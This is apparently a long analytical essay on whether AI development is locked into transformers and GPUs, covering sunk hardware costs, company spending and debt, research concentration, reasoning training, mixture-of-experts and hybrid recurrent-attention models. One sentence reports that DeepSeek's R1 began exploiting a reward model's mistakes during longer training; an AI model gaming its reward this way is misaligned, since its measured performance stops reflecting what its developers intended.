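Suppose a company owns a cluster of chips that costs $3 billion a year to run. A new design would produce the same output on different chips, which would cost $2 billion a year to run plus $3 billion as one year's share of their purchase price. The new design would therefore cost $5 billion a year, so the company should stay with the old one, whether it originally paid $10 billion or $50 billion for the cluster.

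The comparison changes when the old chips wear out. If replacements also cost $3 billion a year, the old design costs $6 billion and the new one is cheaper. A newcomer that owns no chips faces these prices from the start.

| Yearly cost for the same output | Old design | New design | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner whose chips still work | $3 billion | $5 billion | Old |
| Owner whose chips have worn out, or a newcomer | $6 billion | $5 billion | New |
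| Owner, if the new design also runs on the old chips for $2.5 billion | $3 billion | $2.5 billion | New |

The owner might also switch early if the full cost of the new design fell below $3 billion. In the bottom row, the hardware is no obstacle to switching, although the cost of rewriting software might be. Most of the rivals described so far belong in that row because they multiply matrices and run on GPUs.

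If the owner could rent out the old cluster for more than $2 billion a year, it would do better to switch immediately. But if the new design were clearly superior, few people would pay that much to rent the old chips.

Contracts for future purchases are partly sunk costs. A company that has promised to buy $4 billion of chips, with a $1 billion penalty for cancelling, can avoid only $3 billion of that spending. If it can't cancel or resell, it should treat the chips as already bought.

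### What the large companies have spent and borrowed

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to make $720–740 billion of capital investments in 2026, according to their earnings reports, compiled in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Not all of this spending is for AI. Amazon's total includes its retail business, and its cloud division accounted for about two thirds of the total.

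Google's parent, Alphabet, spent $51.4 billion in that quarter, mostly on technical infrastructure. About 65% of the infrastructure money went on servers and networking equipment, which Alphabet expects to use for six years. The other 35% went on data centres, which it expects to use for seven to 40 years. The buildings could house chips for almost any AI design. The six-year figure is an accounting estimate, and Alphabet could retire a chip sooner if it became too expensive to run.

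Such rapid growth makes the companies less tied to their old equipment. The four have spent just over $2 trillion in their entire history, more than $515 billion of it in the first nine months of 2026. A company expanding this fast is always buying new chips, and could choose a different kind for each new building. It might still prefer chips that match its existing ones, for the reasons in Arthur's model.

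Alphabet, however, has already made many of its choices. Fitzgerald quotes its figures of $924 billion in future purchase commitments and $152 billion in leases and other obligations. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that some of these run past 2031. The total includes energy, which any design would need, so it overstates how far Alphabet is committed to particular chips.

Some of these companies now spend more than the cash their operations generate. Rijo (2026) calculated in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* that Alphabet's capital spending was 121% of its operating cash flow in the third quarter. Alphabet also raised $28.7 billion from new notes and $12.4 billion from new shares. According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank of England estimates that large technology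 firms will together issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds this year, about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings, and that their debts and off-balance-sheet commitments exceed $4 trillion.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (26 November 2026) called this financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that stress in one area was increasingly likely to spread. It also warned that the commitments could come under strain if expectations of future AI revenues fell.

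Debt can prevent a company from switching architectures, even though it is sunk like the cost of the chips and has to be repaid whichever architecture the company uses. A heavily indebted company may be unable to borrow another $5 billion for new chips, even for a project that would pay off, because new lenders worry about the old loans. Managers may also hesitate to retire chips early, since they would have to write off the remaining value and report a lower profit. A much cheaper design could also reduce the value of existing data centres and hurt the companies that borrowed to build them.

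### Google DeepMind's case that the paradigm will continue

In April 2025 Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind considered whether the current paradigm could end because progress stalled or because something else replaced it. They based their safety plans on neither possibility, but acknowledged that a replacement would force them to rethink those plans. They define the paradigm broadly enough that it could continue without the transformer.

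Shah and colleagues thought AI progress was unlikely to stall before 2030 because computation, data and algorithmic efficiency could all keep growing at their historical rates. The computation used in the largest training runs had been growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a company starting from GPT-4 in 2023 would have reached about 10²⁷ operations per training run by 2026. Most of this year's Claude models used less than a tenth of that, yet some of them advanced the frontier. Progress has continued, as Shah and colleagues expected, but it has depended less on larger runs and more on better algorithms than the historical trend suggested.

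They gave three reasons why a replacement was unlikely.

The current paradigm had a first-mover advantage. Companies had invested heavily in infrastructure that would work less efficiently for a new paradigm. Universities and companies had also trained a large workforce in the relevant skills. Coursera, an online education company, counted 6.8 million enrolments in its AI courses in 2023.

The advantage in capital has grown enormously since then, but it favours companies that own data centres more than it favours any one architecture. If a rival architecture runs well on GPUs, the same companies can adopt it. The advantage in expertise is more specific to transformers, as the tuning gap showed, although AI systems that write kernels have begun to reduce it.

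As long as the current paradigm delivers progress, there is less incentive to fund research on alternatives, which looks riskier and takes longer to pay off. Shah and colleagues added that a transition could strand existing assets. By the reasoning above, this should matter only to the extent that the old chips would still have been cheap to use, or that debt and reported profits make switching harder.

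Shah and colleagues also noted the counterargument that rising costs make cheaper alternatives more attractive, but they still expected the current paradigm to attract the vast majority of research investment, and it has. The counterargument has since become stronger. The four large companies had $62 billion of free cash flow over the past year, 70% less than a year earlier, so they have more reason to want a design that halves their costs.

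**No mature alternative.** Shah and colleagues knew of nothing close to competitive. Their examples were computer emulations of human brains and systems that make little use of learning, and neither has come close to the frontier since. But this reason partly depends on the other two. If skills, capital and incentives all favour one paradigm, its rivals will stay immature whether or not they are any good. The argument is therefore partly circular, a criticism David made of similar arguments.

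### Has AI research narrowed?

If expertise and incentives favour one approach, researchers should be converging on it. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, looked for such convergence in 1.84 million papers posted online up to August 2020. They selected about 100,000 papers that researchers had filed under AI or machine learning, or that used the same vocabulary. They then used a statistical model to sort the words in the abstracts into topics, and kept 557 topics after removing generic ones.

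They then measured diversity in three ways. One measure looks at how evenly the papers are spread over topics, and another at how different the topics are from one another. The third, the Rao–Stirling index, combines the two:

D = Σ pᵢ · pⱼ · dᵢⱼ

Here pᵢ and pⱼ are the shares of two topics, dᵢⱼ is the distance between them, and the sum runs over all pairs of different topics, counted in both orders. Two topics are close if they often appear in the same papers. Suppose a field has just two topics, 0.8 apart. If each has half the papers, D is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. If one grows to 90% of the papers, D falls to 0.14, even if nobody has abandoned the other.

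The evenness measure and the combined index rose strongly after 2012 and then stagnated from 2017. Some checks with other methods showed a decline. The number of papers was growing very fast at the time, and 60% of them appeared after 2018, so one might have expected a wider range of topics.

Klinger and colleagues also compared random samples of 1,000 papers with and without company researchers, and the company samples were less diverse on every measure. *Is there a narrowing of AI research?*, an OECD chapter that summarises the study, reports the same pattern for individual organisations after adjusting for their output. The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, because only three of the 12 estimates for companies in the regressions on evenness and the combined index were more than twice their standard error, though all 12 were negative. MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon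 were among the institutions with the narrowest research.

Newer studies cover computer science as a whole. In *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) took the most distinctive words from 7.2 million abstracts and calculated a Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all words are equally common and approaches 1 if a few dominate. The coefficient had been flat for decades but rose from 0.26 to 0.33 in the eight years after 2017, when the transformer appeared. AI's share of computer science papers rose from 40% to over 55%.

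Lu and colleagues also found that 54% of researchers' 919,000 moves between subfields ended in AI. If the other 46% were all moves out of AI, the field's net gain would be only about 70,000 moves.

*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the vocabulary of pairs of papers, including 438,000 in computer science. The computer science papers became steadily more alike from 2015, two years before the transformer, and the trend slowed slightly after 2021, so the timing doesn't clearly point to the transformer as the cause. Similarity hardly changed in mathematics and physics. Bekkerman and colleagues attribute the trend to researchers concentrating on deep learning and, later, generative AI.

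These results are compatible if computer scientists were moving into AI while AI was still broadening, at least until 2017. Lu and colleagues found that after each breakthrough, AI produced more new ideas than other fields and lost fewer. They argue that the new ideas then run out faster each time, because a bigger success leaves less variety to build on. But they accept that the data since 2022 are too limited to be sure.

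Research on language is heavily concentrated on large language models. By late 2024, they featured in 75% of papers published through the Association for Computational Linguistics, the field's main scholarly society, according to *LLLMs* (2025). *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) reports that the number of papers on many older, task-specific topics has stagnated at the association's annual conference. However, the 75% includes papers on the failures of language models, and would include papers on language models without attention. None of these studies counts papers by architecture, so they can't show how much work on alternatives to the transformer has been lost.

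The OECD chapter also raises the possibility that concentration is efficient, because fewer people waste time on dead ends. The argument against assuming so is that everyone benefits from variety, but whoever keeps a neglected approach alive bears the burden, as with the trials in Cowan's model.

### Two insiders on scaling

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, a start-up, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that scaling had taken up so much attention that everyone started doing the same thing, and that there were now more companies than ideas. He described 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and expected a return to an age of research, though with much bigger computers. He also pointed out that the inventors of the transformer had needed a few dozen GPUs at most.

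Llion Jones, one of those inventors and a co-founder of Sakana AI, said at the TED AI conference in October 2025 that the influx of money and talent had narrowed research. He said investors want returns and researchers fear that competitors will publish first, so both prefer safe projects. He recalled that the transformer came out of informal conversations among people free to choose their own work, and said he would spend far less of his time on transformers.

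Both men lead companies that benefit if investors believe new ideas are scarce and valuable, so their accounts are better evidence of why researchers avoid alternatives than of whether a better alternative exists. Sutskever doesn't claim that scaling was a mistake, and his complaint is compatible with the view that it was the best use of most people's time until recently.

### Money for other approaches

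Investors have nevertheless put large sums into companies that promise something different.

| Company | Money | What it would change |
|---|---|---|
| AMI Labs, founded by Yann LeCun | $1.03 billion, March 2026 | The model predicts an abstract description of what happens next, instead of the next word or pixel |
| Ineffable Intelligence, founded by David Silver | $1.1 billion, April 2026 | The model learns from its own trial and error instead of human text |
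| Core Automation, founded by Jerry Tworek | Reportedly sought $500 million to $1 billion in January 2026 | The model keeps learning after release and needs less data, possibly without a transformer |
| Pathway | $10 million in an early round, 2024 | A network of neurons with mostly local connections replaces the transformer |
| Unconventional AI | $475 million | Oscillators replace conventional chips |

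All five companies would keep the most basic commitment, learning from data with neural networks or something very similar. Any of them could succeed without proving Google DeepMind wrong. Silver led the work on the program that mastered Go, and Shah and colleagues use that kind of system as one of their two examples of the current paradigm. AMI Labs would change what the model predicts, but could still use a transformer to do it. Pathway challenges the transformer most directly and has the least money in the table.

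AMI Labs and Ineffable Intelligence raised $2.1 billion between them, roughly what the four large companies spend on buildings and equipment in a day. But a company can find out whether its idea works without matching that spending. At the prices assumed earlier, a series of tests up to 10²⁵ operations costs about $58 million, so $1 billion would pay for 17 such series, before salaries and post-training. If the results were good and the design ran on GPUs, the company could rent chips from the owners of existing data centres or sell them the design.

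A design whose only advantage was being easier to understand would attract less of this funding. The OECD chapter suggests that governments pay for research outside deep learning, create benchmarks that expose deep learning's weaknesses and penalise the harm it does to others, which would give developers a financial reason to look at alternatives. It warns that governments would have to counter massive private investment. They could afford $58 million for a test even though they could not match $720 billion a year.

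## Changes since 2024 that kept the transformer

The companies spending this money have changed their models a great deal since 2024. They have trained models to reason at length before answering and built models that use only a small share of their weights for each token. Both changes spread through the industry, but neither required developers to give up transformers or GPUs, so they are only limited evidence that AI isn't locked in.

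### Learning to reason from answers a program can check

By 2022 researchers knew that language models solve more problems if they write out intermediate steps. They could also ask a model the same question many times and take the most common answer. According to slides from Stanford's reinforcement learning course CS224R (2026), this second method raised one model's score on a set of math problems from 33.6% to 50.3%, but the score stopped improving before 100 answers.

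OpenAI went further with o1, previewed in September 2024, by using reinforcement learning to train the model to make better use of its intermediate steps. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that GPT-4o, an earlier model, solved 12% of the problems on the AIME, a difficult mathematics exam for American high-school students, while o1 solved 74%. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised o1's score to 83%, and using a trained scoring function to choose among 1,000 answers raised it to 93%. Accuracy also rose steadily as o1 got more reinforcement learning or more time to answer. Developers could now improve results by using more computation while a model is answering, called test-time computation, as well as during training.

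OpenAI did not publish the details of its method. *o1 a technical primer* concludes that o1 has no separate search program and instead learned to search by writing out its reasoning. In January 2025 DeepSeek published a method that gave similar results. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a loop with five steps:

1. The model writes 16 answers to each of 32 questions, with its reasoning before each answer.
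2. A program checks the answers, for example by comparing a number with the known solution or running code on test cases. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, plus a reward for following the required format.
3. The program compares each answer's reward r with the rewards of all 16 answers to the same question, which gives the answer's advantage: A = (r − mean)/(standard deviation).
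4. Gradient descent makes the answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Two limits stop the model from changing too much at once.
5. The updated model answers new questions.

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and all follow the format. Each correct answer then has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from that question.

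The loop therefore needs a model that already succeeds sometimes. If a model solves a problem 15.6% of the time, it has a 93% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. If it solves the problem 0.1% of the time, the chance is 1.6%. DeepSeek could start from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a large transformer it had already pre-trained. A rival architecture without a strong pre-trained model would gain much less from the same loop.

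DeepSeek ran 10,400 steps of this training, and the model's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as frequent. This first version, R1-Zero, sometimes mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek added written examples and further reinforcement learning to produce R1, which scored 79.8% on AIME, compared with 79.2% for the December 2024 version of o1. Some AIME problems may have leaked into the pre-training data, but R1 also scored 78.8% on a Chinese mathematics contest that was newer than the data. DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary chat model built on the same base, scored 43.2% on that contest.

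The method works best when a program can check the answers reliably. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs for this reason. It used a model trained to score helpfulness only in the last 400 steps of R1's training, because with longer training R1 began to exploit the scoring model's mistakes. R1 was only slightly better than DeepSeek-V3 at software engineering, where tests took too long for large-scale reinforcement learning.

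R1 changed only one of the five layers of commitment, the training recipe. It is still a transformer that generates one token at a time. DeepSeek reused its pre-trained weights, the same type of GPU and much of its training software. It had to add questions, answer checkers and a system that alternates between generating answers and updating the model. By DeepSeek's own figures, this training cost $294,000, about 5% of the $5.6 million for DeepSeek-V3. Neither figure includes earlier experiments.

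By late 2026 this kind of training is a standard part of building a leading model, and OpenAI has marked o1 as deprecated. Its share of the computation may also rise as models grow. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) estimates that the best share for reinforcement learning rises from about 20% for a model with 50 million weights to 28% for one with 680 million. Those models are far smaller than the leading ones, so the best share for a large model could be quite different.

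### Using only some of the weights

A mixture-of-experts model replaces the small network beside attention with many smaller ones, called experts, and adds a router that sends each token to a few of them. A dense model uses all its weights for every token.

For each token, DeepSeek-V3's router scores each of a layer's 256 experts, based on the dot product of the token's vector and a vector that represents the expert, and picks the eight with the highest scores. The layer adds the outputs of these eight, weighted by score, to the output of another expert that processes every token.

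Routers can send most tokens to a few experts and leave the others idle. To address this, the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (DeepSeek-AI, 2024) describes adding a small correction to each expert's score when the router chooses between them. After every training step, the correction falls by 0.001 for overloaded experts and rises by 0.001 for underused ones.

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for each token, or about 1 in 18. At six operations per active weight per token, its 14.8 trillion training tokens required

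6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

A dense model with 671 billion weights would have needed about 6 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations to train. At the same chip efficiency, training it would have cost about $100 million instead of $5.6 million.

This overstates the saving, because the dense model would probably have been better. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which is dense, uses 11 times as many weights per token as DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek's base model scored higher on a set of mathematics problems (61.6% against 49.0%) but was slightly worse at predicting a standard collection of text. The two models were also trained on different data. Estimates of the efficiency gain at equal quality are closer to twofold, which still saves a lot of money on a large training run.

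The saving doesn't extend to memory, because all the experts have to be loaded. At one byte per weight, DeepSeek-V3 needs at least nine 80-gigabyte GPUs, whereas a dense model with 37 billion weights would fit on one. DeepSeek generated text on groups of at least 320 GPUs, most of them holding a single expert. The design suits companies that already own large clusters and serve many users at once.

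Mixtures of experts are now common among large models. Google's Gemini 3 Pro is one, and *Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026) compares a new model of this kind to four that have public weights, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026). Dense models are still a reasonable choice at smaller sizes. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, compares a dense model of 14 billion weights with a mixture of experts that uses 3 billion of its 30 billion weights per token. The mixture is faster and can reach better performance, but it needs more memory, is less stable in training and does not work with the standard version of DeepSeek's reinforcement learning algorithm. DeepSeek still trained R1 as a mixture of experts, and credits one of its researchers with work on keeping such training stable.

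### Four months and seven years

| | Reinforcement learning for reasoning | Mixture of experts |
|---|---|---|
| Layer that changed | Training recipe | Transformer, but only the network beside attention |
| Time to spread | Four months from o1's preview to DeepSeek-R1 | Seven years from an influential 2017 design to DeepSeek-V3 |
| Reused | Chips, pre-trained weights, most software | Chips, attention, many training methods |
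| New | Questions, checkers, a system for generating answers during training | Router, communication software, usually a new pre-training run |

The change in recipe was a little harder than four months suggests, because DeepSeek wasn't starting from nothing. It had already used the same reinforcement learning algorithm in DeepSeek-V2, which came out in May 2024, before OpenAI's o1.

The delay for experts, on the other hand, was shorter than seven years. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) traces their use in transformers to GShard, a Google translation system from 2020, and argues that DeepSeek-V3 was not a sudden breakthrough. In late 2023, about a year before DeepSeek-V3, the French company Mistral released Mixtral, which has 46.7 billion weights, 13 billion of them active (*Assembly of Experts*, 2025).

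Even so, the architecture took much longer to change than the recipe, although the new design left attention unchanged and ran on ordinary GPUs. The engineering must be part of the reason. DeepSeek wrote new software to move tokens between experts on different machines, which occupied 20 of the 132 processing units on each GPU, and asked chipmakers to build separate circuits for the job. Accumulated know-how has since made the design easier to adopt. *Let's Scale Step by Step* describes finding a good learning rate with small trial runs that together used about 1% as much computation as the full run. Developers may not always need to train from scratch, either, since *UMoE* (2026) cites several methods for turning a trained dense model into a mixture of experts.

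### What counts as a new paradigm?

People who see the field as flexible can point out that a competitor matched a leading laboratory's new training method within months. People who see lock-in can reply that developers adopted both changes because the changes fitted their existing chips and models. In terms of Arthur's model, the changes improved technology A and made switching to B less attractive.

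The disagreement also affects forecasts. Some sceptics argue that language models can never become artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities, and that AGI must be far off because it needs a new paradigm. Scott Alexander (2026), in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, replies that a new paradigm might not take long. He lists the steps that led to present models, including deep learning around 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022 and test-time computation in 2024. AGI could build on most of these steps or only on early ones. By Alexander's account, Yann LeCun thinks it may come from deep learning but not from language models, while the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expects deep learning combined with something else. Marcus answered "Probably so" to the title question of his *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*,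 part of an earlier exchange with Alexander.

Alexander estimates the wait with Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted t years will last about t more. A simple version gives the chance of a change within x years as

P = x/(t + x)

Alexander calculates that, because the transformer is nine years old, the chance of a comparable advance is 25% within three years and 50% within nine. For an advance as large as deep learning, which is 16 years old by his count, the chance reaches 25% after about five years. He thinks the real wait will be shorter because the number of researchers has grown so fast.

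But the same formula gives a 25% chance that the next transformer-sized advance takes more than 27 years. Its result also depends on which events count as landmarks. Alexander's list has a 43-year gap between the multi-layer perceptron (an early network with several layers) in 1967 and modern deep learning. If Hooker is right, unsuitable chips caused much of that delay, and the formula doesn't account for them.

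Alexander's other argument doesn't depend on the formula. He expects laboratories to avoid risky new paradigms while scaling still works. If scaling stopped working, he thinks they would spend a few months trying proposals they already had, then scale up the best one on the computers they already own. The history of the two changes gives reason to doubt that a few months would be enough. Reinforcement learning worked quickly because pre-trained transformers could already solve some of the problems. Mixture-of-experts models took years to become common even though they kept most of the transformer. A design that had to start without good weights, fast kernels or tuned settings would probably take longer than either, however many GPUs its developers had.

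He could still be right about a design that learns by gradient descent and runs well on GPUs, especially if AI systems write the kernels and do much of the tuning. The next paradigm may also not look like a break from the current one. Even the transformer was worth less than two years of ordinary progress, according to the lower estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. Alexander's claim that laboratories won't take the risk while scaling works is harder to reconcile with the view that the field is flexible. It implies that laboratories would change direction to keep capabilities growing, but that isn't evidence that they would do so for safety.

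The two changes also help architectures other than the transformer. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning loop requires a model that can assign probabilities to its answers, and a recurrent network can do that too. Experts can also work alongside other kinds of layer. Raschka's *Beyond Standard LLMs* describes Qwen3-Next, a 2025 model that uses experts in every layer but full attention in only one layer in four.

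Longer reasoning gives developers a new reason to replace attention, which stores keys and values for every token. In the later part of its training, R1-Zero could write up to 65,536 tokens per answer. At DeepSeek-V3's 70 kilobytes per token, the keys and values for an answer of that length take up 4.6 gigabytes. A recurrent layer's memory would not grow with the length of the answer.

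## Attempts to replace attention and word-by-word generation

Attention takes so much computation on long texts that developers have a strong commercial reason to replace it. Their attempts are a direct test of whether AI can be built without the transformer.

### What a million tokens costs

In a transformer with 7 billion weights, 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, multiplying by the weights takes about 14 billion operations per token, however long the text is. In each layer, attention takes another 4 × 4,096 operations for every earlier token, because it computes a dot product with that token's key and then adds in its value. In a text of 1,000 tokens, the average token has 500 others before it, so attention adds about 0.26 billion operations per token. In a text of a million tokens, it adds about 262 billion. Attention and multiplying by the weights take the same number of operations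 when the text is about 53,000 tokens long.

Memory grows only in proportion to the length, but it can still be the tighter limit. Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, uses attention in 24 of its 93 layers. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists its stored keys and values at about 28,000 bytes (27 KiB) per token. If all 93 layers used the same kind of attention, they would take up about 107,000 bytes per token.

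| | 1,000 tokens | 1,000,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of tokens that attention compares | about 500,000 | about 500 billion |
| Attention's share of the computation (7-billion-weight example) | 2% | 95% |
| Keys and values if all 93 of Kimi K3's layers used attention | 107 MB | 107 GB |
| Keys and values with 24 attention layers | 28 MB | 28 GB |

The chip has to reread all the stored keys and values for every token it generates. NVIDIA's Rubin GPU would take about 5 milliseconds to read 107 GB and about 1.3 milliseconds to read 28 GB, not counting any other work.

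### A memory of fixed size

An attention layer has to keep every key because of softmax. Without it, the output for a query q is the sum of all the values, each weighted by the dot product of its key with q. That sum can be rearranged:

Σ vᵢ(kᵢ · q) = (Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ) q = S q

The matrix S doesn't depend on the query, so the layer can build it up as it processes the text and discard the keys and values. Researchers call this linear attention because its computation grows in proportion to the length of the text. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) proves that linear attention is a kind of recurrent layer, the same connection that Mamba-2 used in the other direction. If each key and value has 128 numbers, S has 16,384, as many as standard attention stores for 64 tokens.

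Linear attention dates from around 2020, but Raschka writes that the early versions made models less accurate and that he never saw one in a leading open-weight model. One weakness is that plain addition never corrects an old entry. *Gated Delta Networks* (2024) introduced Gated DeltaNet, which updates the memory like this:

S ← αS + β(v − αSk)kᵀ

Here α sets how much of the old memory is kept, and αSk is the value that the memory currently returns for the key k. The layer subtracts this from the new value v and writes the difference into memory, scaled by β.

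Exact recall still suffers because keys can interfere with one another. Suppose the memory holds the value 10 under key a, and the layer now stores 20 under key b, with α and β both equal to 1. If the keys are perpendicular (dot product 0), the memory returns both values correctly. If their dot product is 0.6, the memory already returns 6 for b, so the layer adds 14. Key b then correctly returns 20, but key a returns 10 + 0.6 × 14 = 18.4 instead of 10. At most 128 128-dimensional vectors can all be perpendicular to one another, so some keys must overlap in a long text. Attention avoids this interference by storing each key and value separately. *Gated Delta Networks* acknowledges the problem and adds attention over the most recent tokens.

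Finer control over forgetting improves performance. Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet use a single decay rate per head, a limit Mamba-2's designers accepted for speed. Kimi Delta Attention, Moonshot's version, has a separate rate for each row of the memory. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that replacing Gated DeltaNet with Kimi Delta Attention in models of 5 to 15 billion weights lowered the loss by about 0.02 and raised mathematics scores by 2 to 6 percentage points.

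Recurrent layers also have an advantage over attention in following a situation as it changes. A simple test is to read a string of 0s and 1s and say whether the number of 1s is odd. A layer could start with a state of 1 and multiply it by −1 each time it reads a 1, so the sign gives the answer. But Mamba-2 multiplies its state only by numbers between 0 and 1, which can shrink it but never flip its sign. Mamba-3 uses complex numbers, so multiplying can also rotate the state, and half a turn is the same as multiplying by −1. Lahoti and colleagues report that with this change, Mamba-3 almost perfectly solves arithmetic tasks on which Mamba-2 does no better than guessing. One version of Mamba-3 also matches Mamba-2's performance at language modelling with half as much memory.

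### What theorists have proved

Some of the computation attention requires may be unavoidable. Dubach's *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* describes a proof by Keles and colleagues that no program can compute attention in less than quadratic time unless a conjecture about how hard certain problems are is false. This limits how much faster attention can be computed, but a different kind of layer might do the same job.

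Again assuming a conjecture, Alman and Yu proved a stronger result, that transformers can do some tasks that no method can do in substantially less than quadratic time. One such task is finding the two most similar documents in a large collection, where the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of documents. The result covers every architecture that runs in substantially less than quadratic time, including ones nobody has invented. However, it is about the hardest cases, and it doesn't show how often a user needs a model to compare everything with everything else. A model that can run code could also leave the comparison to an ordinary program.

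Transformers have limits too, because a fixed number of layers can carry out only so many steps in sequence. For example, a task might be to read a text that puts objects in numbered boxes and describes thousands of swaps, then give the serial number of the object in box 3. Recurrence is good at following the swaps, and attention is good at finding the serial number, which may appear only once, near the beginning. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that a mixture of the two can express some problems related to running code that neither can express alone. Part of the proof relies on an unproved conjecture, according to *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026), which proves a similar result without one. A transformer can often get around its limit by writing out intermediate steps, so in practice a hybrid's advantage may be that it needs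 fewer of them.

### Hybrids in practice

Most developers who adopt recurrent layers keep some attention. They usually replace three layers in four:

| Model | Total weights | Cheaper layers | Attention layers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next (2025) | 80 billion | 36 Gated DeltaNet | 12 | 3:1 |
| Olmo Hybrid (2026) | 7 billion | Gated DeltaNet | one in four | 3:1 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (June 2026) | 550 billion | 48 Mamba-2 | 12 | 4:1 |
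| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 2.8 trillion | 69 Kimi Delta Attention | 24 | about 3:1 |
| Ling 3.1 Flash (October 2026) | 560 billion | 63 Kimi Delta Attention | 9 | 7:1 |

The best public comparison is Olmo Hybrid, from the Allen Institute for AI. Merrill and colleagues replaced three quarters of the layers in an existing transformer, Olmo 3 7B, with Gated DeltaNet and trained the result on up to 6 trillion tokens, keeping the rest of the recipe as similar as they could. The hybrid reached the transformer's loss with 35% fewer tokens, and its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, with 49% fewer. It was slightly worse at code after pre-training (17.1 against 19.6) and slightly better after a further stage of training (32.9 against 32.1), though that stage used somewhat different data and a larger batch size.

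On RULER, a test of finding and using information in long texts, Merrill and colleagues report a gain of 14.1 points at 64,000 tokens. But they also changed how the hybrid represents the position of each token. When the hybrid used the same method as the transformer, the gain was 6 points (76.9 against 70.9), and at 4,000 tokens the hybrid scored 3 points lower. The attention layers they replaced could see only the latest 4,096 tokens. The experiment is therefore good evidence that Gated DeltaNet is better than this short-range attention, but weaker evidence about how the hybrid compares with a transformer that has full attention in every layer.

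Moonshot compared Kimi Linear, a 48-billion-weight hybrid from October 2025, with a full-attention model after training each on 1.4 trillion tokens. *Kimi Linear* reports that the hybrid did better on both short and long texts. The hybrid stores 75% less for each token, as expected from removing three quarters of the attention layers, and generates text up to six times as fast.

Kimi K3 then scaled the design up almost sixtyfold. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that the model improves about 2.5 times as efficiently with computation as Kimi K2. That gain includes the effects of better data and a sparser mixture of experts, so the new layers' contribution is unknown. Moonshot concedes that K3 was behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came closer to the leading models. The programmer Simon Willison reports that at launch it scored 55 on an index by the testing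 firm Artificial Analysis, behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 but ahead of GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon at 53. A hybrid can therefore compete with the strongest models, which makes it hard to argue that recurrence fails at scale.

Moonshot had to replace a lot of software to run Kimi K3. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) describes a design that breaks most of the assumptions in existing programs for running models, including one about prefix caching. When many requests begin with the same text, such as a long code file, a server can process that text once and reuse the stored keys and values. A recurrent layer overwrites its memory as it processes text, so the server has to save copies of that memory at the right moments. Moonshot charges $3.00 per million input tokens but only $0.30 if it can reuse earlier work, so a design that prevented reuse would be hard to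 sell. The company wrote the missing code and contributed it to vLLM, a widely used program for running models.

Moonshot says an early version of its K3 model did most of the team's kernel optimisation late in the project. LMSYS worked with Moonshot and NVIDIA and had its own software ready on the day of release. A small group with an unknown architecture could not count on that much help.

### MiniMax goes back

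The Chinese company MiniMax abandoned hybrids at about the time Moonshot was adopting them. MiniMax-M1, released in June 2025 with 456 billion weights, combined attention with a linear form called Lightning Attention. MiniMax-M2, released in October, used full attention in every layer.

Sun, who led M2's pre-training, explains the decision in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* Small tests were misleading even for MiniMax, which had the money to run large ones. Its small hybrids had matched full attention on the standard tests of the time, but at larger scale they were clearly worse at multi-hop reasoning, which combines information from different places. The team devised a quicker test for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it passed, but did not know whether the test would still predict performance in an even larger model. Performance on harder tasks also takes far more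 computation to measure reliably.

The software was also a problem. In theory, linear attention starts to need less computation than full attention at a few thousand tokens, but Sun writes that many linear designs leave much of a GPU idle even during training and are more sensitive to rounding, which had caused serious trouble in M1's reinforcement learning. MiniMax also lacked good solutions for prefix caching and for speculative decoding, in which a fast method drafts several tokens and the main model checks them together.

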